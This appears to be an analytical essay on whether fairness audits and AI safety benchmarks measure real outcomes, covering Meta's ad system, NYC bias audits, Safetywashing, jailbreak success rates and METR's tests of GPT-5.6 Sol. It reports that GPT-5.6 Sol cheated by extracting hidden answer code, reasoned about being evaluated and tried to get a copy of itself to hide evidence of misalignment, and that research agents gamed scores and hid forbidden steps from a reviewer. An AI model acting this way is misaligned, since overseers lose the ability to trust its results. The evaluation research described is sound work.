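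Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works and test it from the outside. The system compares two sets of proportions. One is each group's share of all the advertisements that Meta recently showed to people in the advertiser's chosen audience. The other is the group's share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement. The variance is half the sum of the differences:

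variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

Suppose men and women should each account for 50% of showings, but men account for 40% and women for 60%. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the showings from women to men.

It does this by changing bids. Whenever Meta has space to fill, advertisements compete in an automatic auction on the value

bid × estimated chance of a click (or other response) + quality score

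An advertisement with a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.1 has a value of 0.3 (10 × 0.02 + 0.1), so it loses to a rival worth 0.35. Raising the bid to 15 lifts its value to 0.4, and it wins. The new system raises or lowers bids in this way to bring the audience closer to the expected mix. Advertisers do not see the adjustments.

For housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, the parties agreed that the variance must be no more than 10% by race in 81% of cases and by gender in 91.7% of cases. An outside reviewer checks this every four months. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and the reviewer recalculates the variance from figures Meta supplies. Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the reviewer had confirmed its compliance.

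Imana and colleagues found several ways Meta could satisfy these terms without helping anyone. If an advertisement should be shown equally to men and women, Meta could show it once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. The targets also count advertisements regardless of how many people see them, so Meta could include its largest campaigns in the 19% that may miss the target for race. In a sample of almost 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. The researchers do not claim that Meta did any of this.

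They then bought advertisements to see what the system did in practice. They ran each one twice, once with a housing label to switch the system on and once without. Running a real housing advertisement without the label would have broken Meta's rules, so they used advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They drew their audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and gender. They ran 36 pairs, half testing for race and half for gender, and each advertisement ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

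The system reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them, so it worked by the agreed measure. But it also reduced the average number of people who saw an advertisement by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw it less often than before. For a housing advertisement with a fixed budget, such a result would mean that Meta had made access more equal partly by reducing it for both groups.

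The finding on variance is weaker than it looks. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's expected proportions, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that used the system. This makes those advertisements look close to the target almost by construction. The figures for reach and cost do not depend on this estimate, but they come from small, short campaigns and might not hold for a large landlord. The researchers also tried dividing an advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system, so Meta could probably have complied without the loss. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes a more basic change, in which platforms would ask users what advertisements about economic opportunities they want instead of guessing what is relevant to them.

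Meta had volunteered to use the system for job and credit advertisements as well, although the settlement did not require this. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product advertisement under each label to compare them:

| Label on the advertisement | Black share of showings |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| Housing (court-supervised) | 43–44% |

The comparison covers only one product and three audiences, but it is unusually informative because the company, the software and the advertisement were the same throughout. The main difference was whether Meta had a legal duty to meet a specific numerical target, and the system did much less where Meta had no such duty.

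### Risk scores in Kentucky

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law also encouraged them to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Narayanan quotes research that found the change benefited White defendants more than Black ones because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges.

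An invented example shows how this can happen even if no judge treats two defendants differently because of race. Every defendant starts with a 50% chance of release without bail. After the scores arrive, rural judges raise this to 70% and city judges to 55%:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural counties | 1,000 | 100 | 70% |
| City | 500 | 500 | 55% |
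| Overall release rate | 65% | 57.5% | |

A gap of 7.5 points has appeared where there was none. Testing the score for error-rate parity or predictive parity would not reveal the gap, since the score could satisfy either criterion. Testing each judge separately would not reveal it either.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used records of more than a million Kentucky cases to compare decisions before and after the law. Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more people and over time returned to their old habits. After accounting for regional trends, Stevenson found that the scores had no effect on the racial gap in detention. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that geography was only part of the explanation. Judges were also more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants with moderate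 scores than for similar White defendants.

These studies examine decisions by real judges, not by online volunteers in an artificial experiment. But Kentucky introduced the scores everywhere at once and changed other bail rules in the same law, so researchers can't be sure how much of the change was due to the scores. The studies do show that a fairer score could have left the gap unchanged, because the gap came largely from how judges used the scores.

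### New York City's bias audits

New York City made the bias audit a legal duty for employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor check it every year and must publish a summary. The central figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

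If the software passes 40% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. For products that give scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The four-fifths rule of 1978 uses the same arithmetic, but the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, which would fail that rule, and keep using the software.

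A product can get an excellent ratio without measuring anything. If it gave every applicant a random number, about half of each group would score above the median, so every impact ratio would be close to 1. A typing test for typists might get a ratio of 0.7 because one group had less access to computers at school, even though it accurately predicts who can do the work. The random numbers would do better in the audit. Under disparate impact law, an employer could defend the typing test as job-related. The city adopted only the first step of that legal test, so its audit doesn't check whether the software predicts who can do the job.

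Narayanan thinks employers may not care much about the answer, because interviews also predict performance poorly, and software saves money and provides a legal defence. He adds that companies mostly use these tools to hire for jobs such as shop and call-centre work, and seldom for the psychologists and engineers who build them. As a result, the applicants who have to perform for a machine are mostly low-paid. Impact ratios don't measure this inequality, because each one compares people who applied through the same system.

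Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the software. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it applies only if software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. Letting employers decide also gives an employer with a bad ratio a reason to conclude that it is exempt.

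In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same 32. The department relied on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the right department. People who might have complained therefore had little influence on enforcement.

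Local Law 144 is weak partly because of its metric and partly because of ordinary administrative problems. A better metric would not have helped applicants who couldn't find an audit or report a missing one. The studies measured publication and enforcement, so no one can yet say whether the audits have changed who gets hired.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The impact ratio came from disparate impact law, and the federal government has been cutting back its rules and enforcement under that law since April 2025. In an executive order that month, President Trump told agencies to stop enforcing anti-discrimination law against practices that merely have unequal effects. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact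 Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025). The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education and Labor Departments followed in July. Officials can still use statistics on unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination.

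The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 that ended disparate impact as a basis for enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows them (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). The rule therefore matters more for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. HUD, whose complaint led to Meta's settlement, has proposed deleting its own disparate impact regulations and leaving the subject to the courts (National Law Review, *HUD Proposes Changes to Its Implementation of the Fair Housing Act*, 2026).

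In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that would weaken disparate-impact doctrine in employment. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), an employer would only have to show that a practice was "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The opinion also presumes that aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, although the Supreme Court ruled against both in *Griggs*. The opinion does not bind the courts, but employers will probably use its arguments.

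In October 2026, the EEOC sent for review a final rule that would withdraw the main parts of its 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, these probably include the advice on detecting unequal effects and on showing that a test predicts job performance. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that employers who had validated their tests would also lose the safe harbour the guidelines offered, while applicants could still sue.

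### Whether a metric outlasts its legal support

An auditor in New York can still divide one group's selection rate by another's, but only if they know which group each applicant belongs to. The EEOC has proposed ending both its rules on keeping such records and the annual report in which employers count their workers by race and sex. According to the National Law Review, these changes together could remove the main federal requirement to collect demographic data on applicants. Companies would then have to either choose to collect the data themselves or estimate it, as Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

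Using a metric may also become a legal risk in itself. In its opinion, the Justice Department objects that the old guidelines pushed employers into making decisions because of their racial outcomes. An engineer who sets a separate cutoff for each group, which is technically the best way to equalise error rates, is openly making such decisions. The new lending rule similarly forbids commercial lenders to use race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies for programmes meant for underserved borrowers, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2026).

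How much disparate impact enforcement remains when agencies stop depends largely on who can sue. Little remains under Title VI, because private individuals have been unable to bring disparate impact claims against recipients of federal money since 2001. In Title VII, however, Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute and gave workers the right to sue. When the EEOC withdrew its advice on criminal record checks in October 2026, National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Guidance* (2026) predicted that private lawsuits over such checks would continue. But private plaintiffs have to find a lawyer and know that software was involved.

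State law also puts pressure on companies. In 2026, 26 Meta employees sued over layoffs, claiming that the company's AI tools had unfairly selected people who had disabilities or had taken medical leave. Finance.ua's *ШІ звільняв тих, хто брав лікарняні* (2026) reports that they also accuse Meta of failing to run the bias tests that new laws in California and New York require. Meta denies the claims and says that people made the decisions. If the case goes far enough, a court may have to decide what counts as an adequate test, a question that audit firms and vendors cannot settle themselves.

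Legislatures have also delayed rules for high-risk AI systems. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by these systems, including unlawful differences in impact. The following year, legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. The European Union has postponed the duties that its AI Act places on high-risk systems. Narayanan had credited the act with a comprehensive approach to accountability but wondered whether companies would comply only for show, and the delay means it will take longer to find out.

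The comparison between Meta's housing advertisements and its job and credit advertisements is still the best evidence of what happens without a legal duty. Where it had no such duty, Meta kept the same metric and system under the same name, but with much less effect. If political support falls, the number of companies using fairness metrics could therefore stay high while the standards behind those metrics weaken.

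### Ethics teams inside companies

Companies also hired their own fairness researchers, and those teams were easy to remove. Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the three months after a dispute in late 2020 over a paper on the risks of large language models. A team at Twitter found racial and gender differences in how the company's software cropped photographs, and Twitter largely stopped using the software. It laid off almost the whole team in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

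Budget cuts across the industry explain some closures of responsible AI teams, and a company can move such a team's work to product teams without ending it. But managers can usually close an internal team without outside approval. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, when its advertising system still had more than two years of court supervision left.

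## Studies of whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest safety topic at the main machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2022. Researchers were already arguing about its metric before then. In the best-known experiments, researchers took a photograph that a program classified correctly and changed its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference, but the program then misclassified it. Many others then published defences, which they usually presented as work on security.

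Nearly all the defences assumed the same rules. The attacker receives a random picture and may add any change δ whose size stays within a limit ε:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The score is how often the program still classifies pictures correctly after the most damaging change the researchers can find. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers. They looked for a real attacker who would have to obey the rules and found none. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate the change. Spammers make their images from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

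The formula was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to see, but it usually counts as a large change. Researchers often got the score wrong even under the benchmark's own rules, because the score depends on finding the worst possible change. Later work showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

This is a clear case of the narrowing that critics describe in fairness research, and it happened without any civil rights law or compliance department to encourage it. The criticism came from inside the field. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, had helped write the definition of adversarial examples that the paper adopts. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that there could be good reasons, unrelated to security, to study tiny changes to inputs, but they objected to calling the result security without describing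 an attacker.

### Which safety scores follow capability

A safety score can also rise simply because a model has become better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They began with 12 ordinary tests of ability, including mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and the results of 26 chat models. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as one number can:

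capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's standardised result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on a safety benchmark. If five models came 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety, the rank correlation would be 80%. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In these results a higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse:

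| Benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28% |
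| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could train a larger model, report a better score on one of these benchmarks, and call it progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. Researchers had used QuALITY in experiments on how people can supervise work they cannot easily check, but a high score mostly shows that a model reads well.

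The benchmarks for social bias did comparatively well. Three of the five that Ren and colleagues discuss had low correlations with general capabilities. One of the other two, with a correlation of 77%, is the half of a test called BBQ in which the text supplies the answer. It is there for comparison with the ambiguous half, where the text doesn't contain the answer, so a model that picks someone may be relying on a stereotype. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind nonetheless reported the comparison half as a safety result.

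A high correlation, though, may mean either that the benchmark measures capability rather than safety or that more capable models really are safer in that respect. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is less likely to hurt someone, whatever the reason for the improvement. In either case, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else if a problem shrinks as models grow. Their method is therefore better at showing whether safety research has added anything than at showing whether a model is safe.

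A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as they acknowledge. A benchmark that gave each model a random score would have a correlation near zero, just as random numbers would pass New York's bias audit. Their boldest conclusion, that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide to research, goes well beyond the data. The two benchmarks they tested under "alignment" measure which answers users prefer, and someone worried about a model that hides its goals would not have expected either benchmark to detect such a model.

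### Tests of models that act

More recent benchmarks concern agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, reran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model could rely on any one score. Three of the four covered enough models to compare:

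| Model | R-Judge: harmless records judged harmless | InjecAgent: hidden instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst on R-Judge, where it labelled almost every harmless record unsafe. Judging records and refusing harmful work are different skills, so this disagreement doesn't make either benchmark wrong. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, likewise notes several reports of agents that recognise an action as unsafe and do it anyway. The AgentHarm result is also ambiguous, because the score counts how much of a harmful task the agent completes and ignores whether it refused.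 A model that attempts the task and fails therefore looks as safe as one that refuses.

R-Judge has a further problem in its official score, F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. That F1 is higher than those of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Statisticians already knew about this weakness of F1. The average of the program's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records would be only 0.5.

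Wang and colleagues also found that whether R-Judge scores correlated with capability depended largely on the metric. The F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 among the first nine models they tried. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks also disappeared when they went from seven models to 18. They call all their analyses exploratory, and they ran each model only once per benchmark. Because these results disappeared as they added models, there is reason to be cautious about all studies of this kind, including *Safetywashing*, since 26 models is also a small sample.

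### Fairness researchers and the theory of measurement

Some of the people who exposed weak measurements in fairness research now work on the same problem in AI evaluation. Jacobs and Wallach applied construct validity to fairness in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face when studying democracy or ideology. Their co-authors include Solon Barocas, who co-organised the first fairness workshops, and Su Lin Blodgett, who led the review of 146 papers on bias in language processing.

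They divide measurement into four levels. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans people. It starts with a broad idea of demeaning language, which people disagree about. It narrows this to an explicit definition, such as a list of patterns that includes comparing a group to animals or a disease. Next it builds an instrument, perhaps a set of instructions for human raters. Finally, it applies the instrument to the chatbot's answers to produce the measurements.

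Machine learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third without writing a definition, which makes disagreements hard to locate. People with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational", which is an objection to the definition. A programmer might find that the software fails to count one of the listed patterns, which is a fault in the instrument. Without a written definition, only people who can read the code can make the first objection. CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, gave its paid raters no precise definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counted. It was one of the three bias benchmarks with a low correlation in *Safetywashing*, so it passes that paper's test, but it remains unclear what it measures.

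### One model, two counting rules

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. It is a common measure of how easily people can get a model to misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why rates from different studies often cannot be compared. Alexandra Chouldechova is the statistician who showed why the COMPAS error rates had to differ.

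If a chatbot has a 5% chance of complying each time someone sends it a harmful request, a team that sends 100 such requests once each will get about five harmful answers and report a success rate of 5%. A team that sends each request 20 times, and counts it as a success if any of the 20 answers is harmful, will report a rate of about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Both rates are correct, but the first describes someone who gives up after one refusal, and the second describes someone who keeps trying, which may be the better model of a person who wants to build a bomb. A reader who saw only the percentages would think the second team had tested a far more dangerous chatbot.

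One published study reported that its new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an older attack only 31%. However, the new attack generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most promising, while the old one generated only one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no attack, 50 times each to a Llama 2 model at a setting that makes its answers more random. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 sophisticated attacks had an 88% success rate on that model, though a different program judged the answers.

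Some of the requests may be invalid tests of safety. That earlier study's list of harmful requests included one asking how adult websites charge for subscriptions. A company's rules, reasonably interpreted, would not forbid answering it, yet a model that did would look unsafe.

The judge, usually another model, adds a third source of error. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then the reported rate will on average be

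reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks on each of two chatbots succeed half the time. For one chatbot, the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed attacks as successful. For the other, those rates are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both chatbots, yet it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. Equal accuracy hides unequal errors, much as it did with COMPAS, but between chatbots rather than groups of people. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model, as fairness researchers do for each group of people.

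### How common the faults are

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Nearly half of the benchmarks that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition, and those for alignment often did. Only 16% of all the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and about 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. Because 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, most of these are general habits of machine learning that safety researchers share. Some of the classifications also depended on judgment, since reviewers of the same papers agreed only moderately.

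Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 tested only risks that researchers had already identified and specified. Two could reveal entirely unforeseen risks. Most reported a simple pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

A pass rate also does not measure how often dangerous requests occur. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism. In a collection of real chats, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries, and requests about violence and extremism made up 0.79%. By the formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and one about violence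 or extremism about once in 650. The paper's own figure for violence is higher, but does not follow from its inputs. The estimate holds only if the model refuses real requests as often as those in the benchmark, and it does not measure how much harm an answer does.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Counting rules can matter even more when the model breaks the rules of the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a person would need for it, that the model completes half the time. Strictly, it measures capability, but evaluators use it to judge how dangerous a model could be. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code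 that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR trusts |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the first figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The last figure is nearly seven working weeks. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so decisions about a handful of attempts can change the estimate greatly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

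METR's usual rule makes sense for a customer who wants working software, because stealing the answer key does not produce any. For someone worried about dangerous abilities, the rule may leave out something important, because finding and exploiting a weakness in the test environment is itself a skill that could do damage. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

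### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has no real counterpart in algorithmic fairness. A language model might detect a test and behave differently, but a scoring formula cannot. COMPAS gave a defendant the same score whether a judge or a ProPublica reporter was going to read it. People can still game a fairness metric, as when a company improves its software for the photographs used in an audit.

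An invented example shows what it could do to a benchmark. Suppose a model misbehaves at some rate in real use and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in real use | 2% | 4% |
| Recognises a test | 50% | 95% |
| Misbehaves during testing | 1% | 0.2% |

The new version is twice as bad, but its score is five times better. This would be an extreme case of the warning's second claim, that scores improve while outcomes do not, and a better definition of misbehaviour would not fix it. Recognition could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a blackmail scenario for fiction might play along with a plot that it would refuse to join if it thought the plot was real.

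METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not publish how often this occurred, so readers can't tell from its report how much it changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

METR nevertheless found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and so would probably detect worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore ambiguous, unlike a low false positive rate. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to interpret a clean result, and that a traditional test before release cannot provide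 this. It also credits OpenAI with not penalising the model for what it writes in its chain of thought (the working it produces before an answer), because such penalties could teach a model to hide its intentions.

### The case for measurable targets

Benchmarks may still be useful as targets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks and social bias. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, apply it for about 30 minutes and receive a score.

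Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another gives an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. They rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability and barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The main worry in *Safetywashing* was that better scores could come from building a bigger model, which was impossible here because the model stayed the same size throughout.

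For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the treated models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. These results support both sides of the argument about metrics, because a single metric was a bad target but several different metrics, with another held back as a check, worked well.

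The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 experienced safety researchers, and the agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues point out that picking the highest of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result.

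Some agents also gamed the score by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. A monitor, itself a Claude model, found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded the runs it flagged. The figure doesn't include any cheating the monitor missed. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do alignment research, but the researchers published their code and benchmarks for others to check.

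### What the targets leave out

Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks. They deliberately set aside harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot evaluate, or finding information that a model has learned but does not output. The earlier warning that automated alignment research could produce a badly misleading safety case is about exactly these harder problems, so the study offers little reassurance about it.

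Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, including Narayanan (2026), fear in *Position* that benchmarks steer researchers away from such questions. They grant that shared tests made machine learning unusually productive. But they argue that whether a program has translated a sentence or won a game is a fact about the world, whereas people have to decide together what counts as safe or aligned. Higher scores reflected real progress on the first kind of question, but nobody has shown that they do on the second.

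That distinction is too sharp for factual safety questions, such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. It fits sycophancy or social bias much better, because people disagree about when politeness becomes flattery or a generalisation becomes a stereotype.

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that ideas that look useless by current measures can turn out to matter later. Around 2000, for example, researchers turned from neural networks to a rival method that did better on the benchmarks of the time, but neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight, and we can't tell from them how many unpromising ideas deserved neglect. One of the paper's own examples even counts against this argument, because a leading conference accepted the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, an influential way to generate images, although the inventors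 claimed no better results than existing methods.

They propose a modest remedy, which is to keep benchmarks but add long-term funding and protected places to publish work that nobody can yet score. In AI safety, this might support someone who spends two years looking for a kind of failure that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues' agents could not start on such a failure until a person had found it and worked out how to measure it.

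## Safety thresholds, company commitments and incidents in practice

An employer in New York City can publish a poor bias audit and keep using the audited software. The largest AI developers, however, have policies that are supposed to trigger stronger safeguards when tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability. Whether safety scores have become a substitute for safety depends largely on whether companies act on them when doing so is expensive.

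### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and its top level for hacking ability is Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
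- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition is a number, so someone has to judge whether the test results satisfy it. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks a model to exploit known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did well on that too, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

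OpenAI acted before it was sure that its Astra model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that, after a few days of evaluations, it could not rule out that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this was enough to make OpenAI pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. The framework also required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on September 1, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

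This arrangement has an important advantage over a bias audit. Doubt about the result led to more caution, so OpenAI could not benefit from a vague or unreliable test.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to make a second judgment, that its safeguards were good enough, and here a high score does favour the company. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, though someone who keeps trying has a better chance of success than these figures suggest. OpenAI has other defences, including programs that look for misuse and can stop a task, but it also decided for itself that they were sufficient.

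### A cancelled launch

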